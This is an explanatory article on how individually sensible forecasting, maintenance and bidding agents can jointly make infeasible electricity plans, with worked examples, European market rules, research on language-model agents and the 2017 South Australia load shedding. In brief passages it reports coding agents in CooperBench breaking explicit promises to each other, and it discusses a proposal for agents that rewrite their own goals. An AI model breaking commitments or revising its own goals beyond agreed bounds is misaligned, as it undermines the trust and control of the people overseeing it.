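# Coordination Failures Among Individually Rational Agents in Multi-Agent Energy Systems

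## How an electricity plan is made and which agents make it

A multi-agent energy system is a power company, an electricity market or a whole grid in which several agents together decide how much electricity to produce, store, sell and use. An agent is any decision-maker with its own inputs, goal and actions, such as a computer program, a team of engineers or a firm. Dividing the work is useful because people who understand turbine blades seldom understand auctions. However, even when each agent makes a sensible decision on the information it has, the agents can together promise electricity that the equipment cannot deliver. How this happens depends on how the electricity plan is made and when each part of it becomes fixed.

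### Power, energy and balance

*Power* is the rate at which a unit produces electricity at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW). *Energy* is power added up over time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A 400 MW gas-fired unit at full output produces 100 MWh in a quarter of an hour. A battery is limited in both power and energy. One rated at 100 MW and 200 MWh can run at full power for two hours before it is empty, so its owner could safely offer 100 MW at 6 pm but couldn't supply that much from 6 until 9.

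The wires of a grid store practically no electricity, so generators have to feed in what consumers take out, moment by moment. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes at first from the generators' rotation, which slows them down and lowers the frequency of the alternating current. Too much supply raises the frequency. The British grid runs at 50 hertz. According to *What is frequency?* by NESO, the country's system operator, NESO must routinely keep the frequency within 0.5 hertz of that and aims for within 0.2 hertz in normal conditions. A fault at a power station can move the frequency very quickly, so NESO pays for a service that responds within half a second.

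A *system operator* is the organisation responsible for this balance across a whole grid. NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?* describes a control room that decides, around the clock, who provides electricity. Long before delivery, the operator also checks planned maintenance, compares expected generation with expected demand, and arranges *reserves*, which are capacity kept ready to fill a gap. It is an agent like the others, and its goal is to keep the grid secure. But it generally owns no power stations, and it relies on their owners' reports for much of what it knows about them.

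### From the outage plan to the imbalance bill

Suppose a company owns the gas unit and the battery just described, as well as a wind farm, and wants to sell electricity for a Tuesday in March. The deadlines below are European; other regions use different ones, but the order of the steps is much the same.

Planning for that Tuesday begins the summer before, with maintenance. An *outage* is a period when a generating unit or line is out of service, either planned, as for an overhaul, or forced, as after a breakdown. The company schedules its overhaul based on the unit's running hours, the condition of its parts, when contractors are free and roughly when it expects low prices. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (European Commission, 2017) sets the calendar for units whose availability affects grid security across a border. Before 1 August the company submits an *availability plan* for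 the following year, which marks the unit as available, unavailable or testing on each day. Belgium's operator applies this timeline to all generating and storage units of 25 MW or more, according to Elia's *Design note for the coordination of assets* (2017).

The system operator then looks for combinations of outages that would push the network past its security limits. If it finds one, it tells the companies concerned what conditions they must meet, and it may ask for a different plan. If it doesn't receive an adequate plan, it draws one up itself. Operators exchange preliminary plans before 1 November and settle the final ones before 1 December. A company can still ask for a change after that, but the operator must refuse if the change would create a conflict that nobody can resolve.

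This check concerns network security. It does not compare the company's maintenance dates with its existing or planned sales, so the company has to do that itself.

A *commitment* is a decision that is difficult or impossible to withdraw. An overhaul becomes a commitment on paper gradually, between August and December. It becomes a physical commitment on the morning the fitters open the turbine, after which the unit stays out of service until they have closed it again.

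In the days before delivery, the company starts to rely mainly on forecasts of wind speed, electricity demand and the market price. A forecast isn't binding, and the forecaster can replace it with a better one an hour later, but the decisions other people have already based on it are harder to change.

The most important of these falls at noon on Monday, when bidding closes in the *day-ahead market*, the auction in which companies buy and sell power for each period of the next day. The periods have been 15 minutes long across Europe since 1 October 2025, so an ordinary day has 96 of them (NEMO Committee, *15-Minute MTU in SDAC Was Implemented*, 2025). The company offers a quantity at a price for each period. It bases these offers on Monday morning's forecasts, up to 36 hours before it generates the electricity.

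A single algorithm then sets the prices. It takes the orders from all the exchanges and the transmission capacity available between zones, and looks for the result with the largest economic surplus that keeps flows within that capacity. Companies see preliminary results at 12:45, according to *Day-ahead Market*, a guide from the regional power exchange BSP Southpool. The exchanges still have to confirm these results, and EPEX SPOT's *SDAC fallback manual* provides for days when confirmation comes late. After confirmation, matched orders are firm and cannot be withdrawn, under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/1222* (2015). The algorithm does not account for whether a particular gas unit will be working on Tuesday, so the seller has to know that.

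Once its sales are fixed, the company turns to *unit commitment*, the choice of which generating units to switch on and when. A large gas or coal unit may need hours to start, burns fuel while doing so, and often has to stay on for a minimum time to avoid damage or waste. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2195* (2017) distinguishes a self-dispatching model, in which each plant's representative decides when it runs, from a central dispatching model, in which the system operator decides for all the controllable plants in one calculation that includes each unit's start-up characteristics and the limits of the network. Under self-dispatch, the companies make separate calculations and give the resulting schedules to the operator if it asks for them.

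The operator checks whether the schedules in its area balance in total and whether the available capacity will cover the demand it expects. However, schedules can balance and still include a unit that will not start. Everyone needs a *feasible plan*, one that the equipment and network can carry out within their physical limits. Those limits include each unit's maximum output, how fast it can raise or lower that output, the energy left in each battery and the capacity of each line.

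The company can still make some corrections in the intraday market, which opens after the day-ahead auction. There it can buy back electricity it no longer expects to produce, at whatever price others then ask. Trading across borders used to stop an hour before delivery. In December 2025 the EU's energy regulator approved a limit of 30 minutes (ACER, 2025), and by mid-January 2026 the first borders had adopted it, including the one between Croatia and Slovenia (HOPS, *European intraday market moves closer to real time*, 2026). Other borders have exemptions for now. The later deadline lets companies trade on more recent forecasts, but it doesn't help a unit that needs six hours to start.

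Delivery comes next. An *imbalance* is the difference between the power a party sold or bought and what it delivered or used. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/943* (2019) makes all market participants responsible for the imbalances they cause. Suppose the company sold the gas unit's full 100 MWh for one quarter-hour at €100 per MWh, earning €10,000 in the auction, but a fault limited the unit to 80 MWh. If the imbalance price for that quarter-hour is €300 per MWh, the company pays €6,000 for the missing 20 MWh and keeps €4,000. Had it sold only 80 MWh, it would have earned €8,000. The imbalance price can also be low or negative, depending on the state of the whole system at the time.

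The payment settles the accounts later, but the system operator had to find the 20 MWh during the quarter-hour itself.

### The forecasting, maintenance and bidding agents

Three of the company's agents do most of this planning. The table shows how they typically divide the work. In a small company one person may do all three jobs, and in a large one a department or a piece of software may handle each.

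| Agent | Inputs | Goal | Output | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Weather data, past output, past demand and prices | Small forecast errors | Expected wind output, demand and prices for each period | Minutes to several days ahead, with frequent updates |
| Maintenance | Running hours, sensor readings, service intervals, crews and spare parts | Few breakdowns at low cost | Availability plan; notices of forced outages | Weeks to two years ahead |
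| Bidding | Forecasts, availability, fuel costs, battery charge | Profit after imbalance payments | Day-ahead orders and intraday trades | Minutes to a day or two ahead |

An agent is *individually rational* when it chooses what is best by its own goal, given what it knows and what it expects of the others. All three agents in the table can be individually rational and still know little about one another's difficulties. The forecaster is not rewarded for a profitable bid, and the maintenance planner may never see an imbalance bill. They also work on different schedules. When the bidding agent prepares Monday's offer, the maintenance dates are months old and the wind forecast may be an hour old, and the agent receives both only as numbers.

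European law allows this separation. Under the European Commission's system operation rules, the owner of a plant appoints an "outage planning agent" to plan its availability and, where national rules require schedules, a "scheduling agent" to submit them. The owner may fill both roles itself or give them to two different firms. After a forced outage, the outage planning agent must notify the system operator as soon as possible, giving the reason and expected duration. The company largely decides how quickly the news reaches the people who trade the plant's output.

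### From optimisation programs to language-model agents

Researchers have long treated energy systems as collections of agents. A 2025 tutorial from CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, describes generators, electric vehicles and households with solar panels as agents with private information and their own goals. In such work the agent is often an optimisation program. It receives a forecast, a list of limits and a cost to minimise, and computes the cheapest schedule within those limits. Many of these programs work on a rolling basis. For example, they plan the next day, carry out only the first step, and plan again when new data arrive.

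*EnergyTwin* (Muszynski, Walużenicz and colleagues, 2025) simulates a university campus in which separate agents represent the battery, solar panels, buildings and outside supply. A central "aggregator" plans ahead from forecasts and asks the other agents for offers when it predicts a shortfall. Planning ahead made the simulated campus more self-sufficient and kept more energy in the battery, but the system was not used to run a real campus.

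A *language-model agent* is a large language model that plans, uses tools and acts in a loop. It can read a market manual or an outage report, which an optimisation program cannot, and it can also run the optimisation program. It is weak with quantities because it learns to predict text, and nothing in that training enforces the laws of circuits or the limits on how fast a generator can change its output. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, point out that such a model can write a fluent report on a schedule that breaks physical limits, with no sign of the error in the text. They propose that the model leave every calculation to trusted software, and that a "verification gate" check the result before an operator sees it. Their four case studies, which range from wind forecasting to electric-vehicle charging, are likewise prototypes tested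 on datasets and network models.

Everyday use at power companies is more modest. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, but that uneven results and a lack of audit trails hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* includes 2026 headlines about a partnership between the utility Santee Cooper and Google on AI-driven forecasting, and a New York audit that found risk in utilities' "growing dependency" on AI. California's grid operator has gone somewhat further and brought agentic AI into its outage management system, according to DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last*.

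Managers mostly present these tools as help for their staff. In T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption*, Mike Kerrigan of Southern Company expects utilities to accept AI more readily where it clearly adds to what employees can do. With this approach, people still approve many of the decisions, but a planner who approves a forecast or a maintenance list may have no more information about other departments' plans than the software had.

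## Why separately sensible decisions can add up to an impossible plan

When several agents share the planning, each mostly checks its own decision against its own limits. The maintenance planner checks that a crew is free, and the bidding agent checks that its orders follow the auction's rules. But some of the plant's limits depend on several decisions at once, so a plan can pass every agent's checks and still break one of those limits.

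### Limits on one agent and limits on all of them

Number the agents from 1 to n. Agent i picks a decision xᵢ, such as a maintenance date or a quantity to sell, from its *feasible set* Xᵢ, which contains every decision that its own limits allow. Being individually rational, it picks the one that looks best by its own goal. The plant also requires that

g(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) ≤ 0

where g is the amount by which the combined decisions exceed a physical limit. If the limit is the plant's output, for example, g is the power sold minus the power the plant can produce. This requirement is a *coupling constraint*, a limit on the combined decisions of several agents. Decisions are *jointly infeasible* when each is possible alone but together they make g positive.

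Suppose two wind farms share a power line that carries up to 100 MW, and each farm can send between 0 and 80 MW. If one sends 80 MW and the other 20, the line is full. If both send 80, each is within its own limit, but together they exceed the line's capacity by 60 MW. On a graph with one farm's output along each axis, the farms' separate limits allow every point in a square, but the line's capacity rules out the corner where the total exceeds 100 MW. An owner sending more than 20 MW can't tell from its own output whether the two farms are in that corner.

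If the owners agreed to cap each farm at 50 MW, separate checks would be enough. But on a day when the wind reached only one farm, that farm would have to waste up to 30 MW that the line could have carried.

The same problem appears outside power engineering. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) studied systems in which language-model agents each estimate the probability of one possible outcome. An estimate of 60% is valid by itself, but if exactly one of the outcomes can happen, the estimates must add up to 100%. In one test, four agents each judged the chance that a particular sector would produce the largest stock-market launch by a US AI start-up in 2026, and their answers added up to 250%. Kotawala proved that, when each answer comes from a single agent, separately valid answers guarantee a valid whole only if every combination of them is allowed. If a coupling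 constraint rules out some combinations, the agents can produce a forbidden one even though none of them has made an error it could detect.

### One hour at a small power company

Suppose a company has two 100 MW gas units and a wind farm. Fuel for the gas units costs €50 per MWh, and the wind is free. The forecasting agent expects 60 MW of wind for one hour tomorrow, and this forecast will be exactly right. The company's grid connection limits its sales to 240 MW.

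One of two gas units needs servicing. The maintenance agent has found a crew for tomorrow and takes the unit out of service then, because waiting would cost €3,000 more. Real overhauls last days or weeks, so the €3,000 is only this hour's share of the saving. But the bidding agent assumes that both units will run and sells 240 MW at €80 per MWh.

Each decision is possible on its own. The coupling constraint is that the power sold must not exceed the wind power plus 100 MW for each gas unit in service. With one unit out, the company has 160 MW available and has sold 240 MW, so the shortfall, g, is 80 MW.

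The sale brings in 240 × €80 = €19,200. Fuel for the remaining gas unit costs 100 × €50 = €5,000, and the imbalance of 80 MWh, at say €300 per MWh, costs another €24,000. The company therefore loses €9,800 in that hour. If the bidding agent had sold only 160 MW, the company would have earned €12,800, spent €5,000 on fuel and kept €7,800. If the maintenance agent had postponed the work, the company could have delivered all 240 MW. It would have earned €19,200, spent €9,000 on fuel and €3,000 on the delay, and kept €7,200.

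| | Sell 160 MW | Sell 240 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Service the unit now | €7,800 | −€9,800 |
| Postpone the work | €4,800 | €7,200 |

Either agent could have prevented the loss by changing its own decision, which makes it hard to say who caused it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), calls this *diffuse causation*, in which harm comes from the interaction of many individually reasonable actions and no single step is decisive. Even with better records of exactly what each agent did, an investigator would still find each action reasonable.

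Whether the bidding agent was careless to assume that both units would run depends on what it knew. Each megawatt-hour it sells beyond 160 earns the company €30 if both units run (the €80 price minus €50 of fuel) and loses €220 if one is out (the €80 price minus the €300 imbalance price). If the probability of an outage is p, selling more pays as long as 30(1 − p) is greater than 220p, which is true when p is below 12%. If one of the units is out for five weeks of the year, the chance of an outage on a day about which the agent knows nothing else is just under 10%. An agent with only this average to go on is right to sell the full 240 MW, even if its only goal is the company's total profit.

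### When the agents only lack information

Suppose both agents want the highest profit for the company. Economists call such a group a team. According to *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023), Jacob Marschak introduced the theory of team decisions, in which members minimise the same cost but do not share their information, and Roy Radner worked out how decisions that are best member by member relate to decisions that are best for the team.

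A plan is *person-by-person optimal* if no member can improve the team's result by changing only its own decision. Every plan that is best for the team has this property, as *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) points out, but a plan can have it without being the best. In the table, postponing the work and selling 240 MW is person-by-person optimal, since changing either decision alone lowers the profit. It still earns €600 less than servicing the unit and selling 160 MW, which is also person-by-person optimal.

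So the team has two good plans, but it loses money when the maintenance agent follows one and the bidding agent follows the other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a taxonomy of failures among AI agents, calls this *miscoordination*, where agents have a clear shared objective but fail to align their behaviour to achieve it. It lists *incompatible strategies* as one form. For example, driving is safe when everyone keeps to the same side of the road, whether left or right, but dangerous when drivers choose different sides.

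They tested this in a simulation. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on US driving rules, which have drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which have them move left. Another model described road scenes to both in words, and each chose a move, such as changing lanes, without being able to agree on a side first. A run counted as a failure if their moves blocked an ambulance coming from behind. Copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40 runs (5%), while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%).

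The experiment shows that training each agent to do its own job properly can make the pair perform worse. A maintenance team and a trading desk that each perfect their own routine could have the same problem. The researchers describe the experiment as simple and say it may not reflect driving with real sensors and continuous control. They also picked two rules that were bound to clash, so the 77.5% doesn't measure how often such clashes happen in practice.

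When agents share a goal, the remedy is fairly simple. Hammond and colleagues note that one agent can announce what it intends to do and the others can follow, since no agent has a reason to lie or deviate. If the maintenance agent announces the outage before the auction closes, the bidding agent will sell 160 MW. If it instead announces that the work will wait, the company loses only €600 compared with the best plan, whereas two good plans that do not match cost it €17,600.

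It matters that one agent goes first. Suppose instead that a manager notices the clash and tells both agents at once. The maintenance agent sees a sale of 240 MW and cancels the work, while the bidding agent sees an outage and cuts its sale to 160 MW. The plan is feasible but earns only €4,800. If both react again, the maintenance agent rebooks the crew and the bidding agent goes back up to 240 MW, which brings back the original loss. The agents can repeat this cycle until the auction closes, even though they share a goal and know each other's last decision in full.

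Language-model agents can give inconsistent answers even when they are told the rule their answers must jointly satisfy. Kotawala put 20 forecasting questions to a group of such agents in two versions. In the first, each agent saw only its own outcome. In the second, it also saw the other outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must add up to 100%, and the other agents' answers from the first version. The average error, measured as the distance to the nearest set of estimates that obeys the rule, fell from 0.519 to 0.298 but stayed above zero on every question. This may be partly because the agents all revised their answers at once, as in the example above. In a separate test, a panel of stronger models had an average error 39% lower than a weaker panel's but still broke the rule in nearly all cases. A short calculation that had the rule as an explicit input removed the error completely.

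Letting agents talk freely does not reliably prevent coordination failures either. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents two compatible features to add to the same program. The researchers had written a joint solution to prove the features could work together, but the agents usually had to change overlapping code. Pairs built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that added both features itself. The agents could message each other at any time, which reduced direct clashes between their edits but did not raise the success rate. Many messages were vague or arrived too late, and agents sometimes broke explicit promises. These are 2025 models working on software, so the numbers may not carry over to newer models or to power plants. *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent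 Planning* (2025) found that a shared notebook and an agent that directs the conversation can help, but even that system needed better conflict detection for constraints that link several decisions.

### When the agents' scores reward the bad plan

With the same plant and prices, the company could instead judge the maintenance agent on maintenance costs and the bidding agent on sales revenue. It could then book imbalance bills to a third account that neither agent is responsible for.

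Servicing the unit now saves the maintenance agent €3,000 whatever the bidding agent does. Selling 240 MW instead of 160 raises the bidding agent's revenue from €12,800 to €19,200 whatever the maintenance agent does. Each agent therefore has a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best for it no matter what the others choose. Together, the two choices lose the company €9,800. Even if each agent receives the other's plan a day in advance, neither has a reason to change its own.

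To find out whether its agents lacked information, a company can show each one what the others have decided and ask whether it would now decide differently. If they would all do the same again, the company has to change their goals or limit their choices, because sharing more information through dashboards or meetings won't help.

The obvious fix is to charge the bidding agent for fuel and imbalances. Its best sale is then 160 MW, but it can only work this out if it knows about the outage, so the company must also give it that information. At a market price of €80, this leads to the best plan, but partly by luck. Postponing the maintenance would let the company sell another 80 MWh, each at a profit of the market price minus €50, which makes the delay worthwhile once the price is above €87.50. At €100, the company would make €12,000 by postponing and €11,000 by going ahead, but a maintenance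 agent judged only on its own costs would still go ahead. That plan is feasible but earns the company €1,000 less. An internal price for capacity might correct this, although prices work less well for units that can only be on or off.

The example does not quite fit Hammond and colleagues' definition of *conflict*, in which agents with partly different goals end up with an outcome that is not on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning that some other outcome would be better for at least one agent and worse for none. Both agents already have the best scores they can get, so any other plan would be worse for at least one of them. The owner is the one who loses. If we count the owner as a party who can pay compensation, there is a better outcome for everyone, because cutting the sale to 160 MW makes the owner €17,600 better off and reduces the bidding agent's revenue by only €6,400. Without such payments,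 the problem is better described as badly chosen goals.

The definition fits separate firms more easily. Reid and colleagues describe energy-trading agents that each use as much of a transmission line as their own task requires, until together they overload it and every participant suffers. They say miscoordination can arise under a single owner, and treat "strategic and incentive failures" as a new problem that appears when agents act for different organisations. That division is slightly too sharp, because a single company can create an incentive failure by scoring its departments separately.

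The remedy depends heavily on ownership, because a company can rewrite its own scores but not a competitor's. Separate firms may also have reasons to withhold information. A firm that urgently needs to buy 80 MW would rather its rivals didn't know, since they could raise their prices. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that information is a strategic asset, so selfish agents tend to protect it even when sharing would benefit everyone. An incentive problem can therefore create an information problem as well.

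Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but they think more capable agents could make conflicts worse. This seems right for the company above. A more capable bidding agent whose goal is the company's profit would probably ask about the outage, while one whose goal is revenue would look for more ways to sell.

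### Letting agents develop their own rules

The remedies so far rely on somebody who knows the coupling constraint and can set the agents' goals. In *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that we can't count on this for much longer. ("Machina sapiens" is their term for machines that learn and solve problems independently.) They expect carmakers, utilities and households to separately deploy AI agents that have different goals and keep learning after deployment. They say that game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning usually fix the goals and the rules of interaction in advance, which nobody can do for agents from many developers in changing conditions. They also say that the computation needed to coordinate large numbers of agents grows too quickly. They conclude that agents should be able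 to adjust their own goals, form coalitions and develop "dynamic norms" through feedback from one another.

Li and colleagues also give the example of an electric car charging at home. The car's battery system may restrict charging to make the battery last longer, while the charger tries to charge as fast as possible because power is cheap. Meanwhile, the building's energy system keeps changing its settings to suit the occupants, which makes demand harder for the utility to predict. As in the gas-unit example, they blame both a lack of coordination between developers and goals that were incompatible from the start.

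They propose that a norm can work as a penalty on an agent's goal:

adjusted goal = original goal − α × H

Here H measures the behaviour that the norm discourages, such as hoarding a shared resource, and α sets the size of the penalty. The formula works for the bidding agent if H is the power it has sold but the plant can't deliver. The agent's original goal gives it €80 for each megawatt-hour sold, so any α above €80 limits the sale to 160 MW. With α at €300, the penalty equals the imbalance bill and is charged to the agent that caused the imbalance.

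To calculate H, however, somebody has to know how much power is available, which means knowing the coupling constraint that the agents lacked. Learning the penalty also takes time. In the paper's mathematical model, a norm moves gradually towards its final value. Suppose that the gas unit stays out, and that α starts at zero and covers a tenth of the remaining distance to €300 each day. Its values on the first four days are €0, €30, €57 and €81. The bidding agent sells 80 MW too much on each of the first three days and stops on the fourth, after the company has lost a total of €29,400 in that one hour of the day. Li and colleagues suggest that for self-driving cars "a minor fender bender might teach a valuable lesson about boundaries". On a power grid, the system operator has to find the missing power every time an agent makes such a mistake, and other people may bear the consequences.

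The paper reports no experiment testing whether dynamic norms work. Related simulations give some reason to doubt that coordination will emerge by itself. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four language-model agents drew on a shared energy reserve, each with the goal of keeping its own supply running, and individually harmless actions added up to an avoidable harm. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that language-model agents sharing a limited resource often did worse than well-tuned random choices. Neither test included the evolving norms Li and colleagues describe, so their framework might still do better. But Reid and colleagues suggest that purely voluntary norms may not work among competing firms, because an organisation whose agents hold back soon loses out to those whose agents don't.

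Li and colleagues are more convincing when they say that nobody can settle every interaction in advance. New batteries and chargers connect all the time, and their owners' wishes change. But rules can evolve and still be binding. Reid and colleagues cite research on human communities that have sustained shared resources through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that rise with repeated offences. Power grids are also less open than the roads and homes in the position paper, because a system operator already sets binding conditions for the larger plants. Li and colleagues' argument is probably strongest for small devices behind a household's meter, where no operator sees the individual decisions.

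Li and colleagues also point out a problem with their own proposal. An agent that can rewrite its goal needs a standard for judging whether the new goal is an improvement, and if it can rewrite that standard too, its revisions become arbitrary. They therefore want an "anchoring framework" that keeps revisions within bounds, and they allow norms to be fixed constraints on what agents may do. In an energy system, physical limits are the natural constraints to start with. Agents can negotiate who uses a 100 MW line at 6 pm and what they pay for it, but they cannot agree to send 160 MW through it.

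## How forecast errors and shared beliefs pass between agents

The small power company in the previous section lost money even though its wind forecast was exactly right. Real forecasts are always somewhat wrong, and the agents that receive them often can't tell by how much. Several agents may base their plans on the same forecast, so one error can affect all of those plans.

### A forecast handed on as one number

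Suppose the forecasting agent thinks the company's wind farm is equally likely to produce 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 MW in a certain hour tomorrow. It sends the average, 60 MW, to the other two agents. That is sensible given its goal of keeping errors small, but the average suits neither of them.

In this example, the bidding agent can sell power at €80 per MWh. On an ordinary day, it pays €100 for each megawatt-hour it fails to deliver and gets €40 for each surplus one. Selling one more megawatt-hour then gains €40 if the wind farm produces it and loses €20 if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile if the chance of producing it is above one in three. The farm has a 40% chance of producing at least 80 MW and a 20% chance of producing 100 MW, so the best offer is 80 MW. That brings in €4,160 on average, compared with €4,080 for an offer of 60 MW. If the price for missing power rises to €300, the chance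 of producing the extra megawatt-hour must be above about 85%, and the best offer drops to 20 MW. Offering 60 MW would then cut average revenue from €3,200 to €1,680.

The maintenance agent plans to take a gas unit out of service only if the wind farm is almost certain to replace it with at least 50 MW. Given a forecast of 60 MW, it goes ahead. But the wind farm produces only 20 or 40 MW in two of the five cases, so the plan has a 40% chance of failing. To make this decision, the agent needs to know the lowest of the five outputs, 20 MW.

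Sending every agent a cautious forecast of 20 MW would not solve the problem, because on an ordinary day it would reduce the bidding agent's average revenue by €960. The bidding agent might also lower the forecast again, not knowing that the forecaster had already done so, and the company would then hold back power twice for the same risk.

### Forecasts of different ages and sources

Agents can also plan from different forecasts. Suppose Monday morning's forecast has a weather front bringing wind at noon on Tuesday, and the bidding agent sells 60 MW for delivery from noon to 3 pm. By Monday evening, a newer forecast has the front arriving at 3 pm. The maintenance agent reads this one and books a crew to stop and service the turbines during the calm hours from noon to 3 pm.

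The company is 60 MW short whichever forecast is right. If the older one is right, the turbines stand still while the wind blows, and if the newer one is right, there is no wind to turn them. If both agents had used the older forecast, the plan would have worked as long as the front came at noon. If both had used the newer one, the bidding agent could have started buying the power back in the intraday market.

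Sometimes the rules require different assumptions. In Australia, generators report how much capacity they could make available, both for the coming days and for up to two years ahead. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Energy Regulator v Pelican Point Power Ltd (No 3)* (2024) notes that the long-range figure must assume the weather of an unusually high demand peak, one with a 10% chance of being exceeded, while the rule for the short-range figure doesn't mention this. Gas turbines produce less in hot weather, so a gas power station could correctly report two different capacities for the same afternoon. An agent comparing the two figures needs to know what weather each assumes.

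### When everyone acts on the same forecast

Giving every agent the same up-to-date forecast removes these inconsistencies but can create another problem. Suppose fifty 2 MW batteries with different owners share a *feeder*, a line that carries power from a substation to local customers. The feeder has 60 MW to spare. Each battery needs 2 MWh before morning, and the forecast price is €20 per MWh at 3 am and €22 at 4 am. So each owner's software charges at 3 am, and together the batteries draw 100 MW, 40 MW more than the feeder has to spare.

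If half the batteries waited until 4 am, the feeder would carry 50 MW in each hour, within its limit. Charging those 25 later would cost €4 more per battery, or €100 in total. But no single battery is large enough to cause or prevent the overload, and its owner sees only that one hour is cheaper than the other.

A better price forecast doesn't solve this. If the forecaster works out that the rush will push the 3 am price to €25 and publishes that figure, all fifty batteries move to 4 am, which overloads the feeder an hour later and makes the 3 am forecast wrong. A forecast of equal prices in both hours would be consistent with an even split, but it would give no battery a reason to pick one hour over the other. If each picks at random, more than 30 will choose the same hour on about 12% of nights. Spreading the choice over three hours reduces that to roughly one night in 10,000, although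 the third hour may cost more.

Doh Dinga, van Rijn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Smart Coordination of Flexibility Scheduling in Multi-Carrier Integrated Energy Systems*, cite studies in which this kind of uncoordinated response to low prices made grid congestion worse.

Australia has a measured case of many plants depending on one forecast, although a software fault triggered it rather than a low price. Many Australian wind and solar farms send forecasts of their own output to the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid and electricity market in the east and south of the country. On 19 August 2025, one forecasting company wrongly sent forecasts of 0 MW for many farms at once. Nothing required these farms to stop, so they kept producing power that AEMO's scheduling software had left out of its plan, according to *AEMO declares Scheduling Error*, an analysis on the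 Australian electricity-market website WattClarity. WattClarity's *Three broader questions (re)triggered by the Frequency Spike* puts the gap between planned and actual wind and solar output at about 1,500 MW in each of four five-minute periods. The frequency left its normal band at 11:52 am and peaked at 50.21 hertz at 12:06 pm, according to AEMO's account in WattClarity (2025). The problem eased once the forecasting company withdrew its forecasts and AEMO's own replaced them.

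The number of plants that share an error matters as much as its size. Suppose fifty plants each have a typical forecast error of 30 MW. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the total is typically about 210 MW, but if they all come from the same fault, they add up to 1,500 MW.

### South Australia, 8 February 2017

Such errors combined one evening in South Australia. On 8 February 2017, Adelaide reached 42°C and air conditioners pushed up demand. AEMO resorted to *load shedding*, which means disconnecting some customers to protect the rest of the system. The times below come mainly from AEMO's *System Event Report South Australia, 8 February 2017* (2017), a preliminary account published a week later. They are in market time, half an hour behind Adelaide's clocks.

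| Market time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 pm | AEMO forecasts 175 MW of wind power for the half-hour ending at 6:30 |
| 4 pm | It raises that forecast to 200 MW, just as the wind starts to drop faster than expected |
| 4:07 pm | The energy company Engie reports that 73 MW of generation at Port Lincoln is unavailable |
| 5:18 pm | Another company, Origin, reports the loss of a 20 MW unit |
| 5:25 pm | Flow on Murraylink, a line from the state of Victoria, exceeds its safe limit; AEMO has 30 minutes to correct it |
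| 5:39 pm | AEMO asks about an idle turbine at Engie's Pelican Point power station; Engie says it has no gas for it and would need four hours |
| 6:01 pm | Engie now says the turbine could connect by 7:00 and reach full output by 7:45 |
| 6:03 pm | AEMO orders a cut of 100 MW |
| 6:10–6:20 pm | The local network company disconnects about 300 MW |
| 6:40 pm | AEMO asks for all customers to be reconnected |
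| 7:08 pm | The last customers have power again |

The demand forecast was too low all afternoon. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Electricity spot prices above $5000/MWh* (2017) compares the forecasts with actual demand. For the half-hour ending at 6 pm, AEMO forecast 2,660 MW twelve hours ahead and 2,733 MW four hours ahead, but actual demand was 3,046 MW. Even the forecast made half an hour ahead was 90 MW too low.

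Much of this error came from the temperature forecasts. AEMO averaged the forecasts of two weather companies, and from midday these were mostly too low. Averaging helps when forecasters make different mistakes, but both companies used measurements from the same national weather bureau. The AER also concluded that AEMO did not seem to be checking the forecasts against measured temperatures.

The low demand forecast, together with a wind forecast that was too high, led to a low price forecast. Four hours ahead, AEMO forecast a price of 579 Australian dollars per MWh for the half-hour ending at 6 pm, but the actual price was $13,160. A trader deciding at 2 pm whether to buy gas for another turbine therefore had far less reason to buy it than if the forecast had been accurate.

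Supply was also lower than expected. At 6 pm the state's wind farms produced about 100 MW, half the latest forecast. Two gas units with a combined capacity of 285 MW, including the idle one at Pelican Point, had been unavailable from the start, and another 153 MW became unavailable after 4 pm. Heat caused part of that later loss by reducing the output of a large gas unit, and it also raised demand. Nearly all the other gas and diesel units were running at or near full capacity.

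AEMO's warning system for such days relied on single-number forecasts. When it expected less than 200 MW of spare capacity, AEMO issued a level 2 forecast warning, meaning that the loss of the largest unit would probably force it to cut off customers. At 4 pm, according to the Federal Court of Australia, it expected 226 MW, so it issued no such warning. But its four-hour demand forecasts that afternoon were typically almost 300 MW too low, which made the 26 MW margin meaningless. AEMO's annual forecast had included demand this high. WattClarity's *Initial Analysis* points out that demand that evening matched the level the annual forecast expected to be exceeded only one year in ten. The afternoon's warning system did not take that range into account.

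### What better forecasts alone would have changed

The AER thinks more accurate forecasts would probably have revealed the shortage earlier and given AEMO more options, such as ordering Engie to start the idle turbine. Engie first estimated that starting it would take four hours, in which case AEMO would have had to give the order by about 2 pm.

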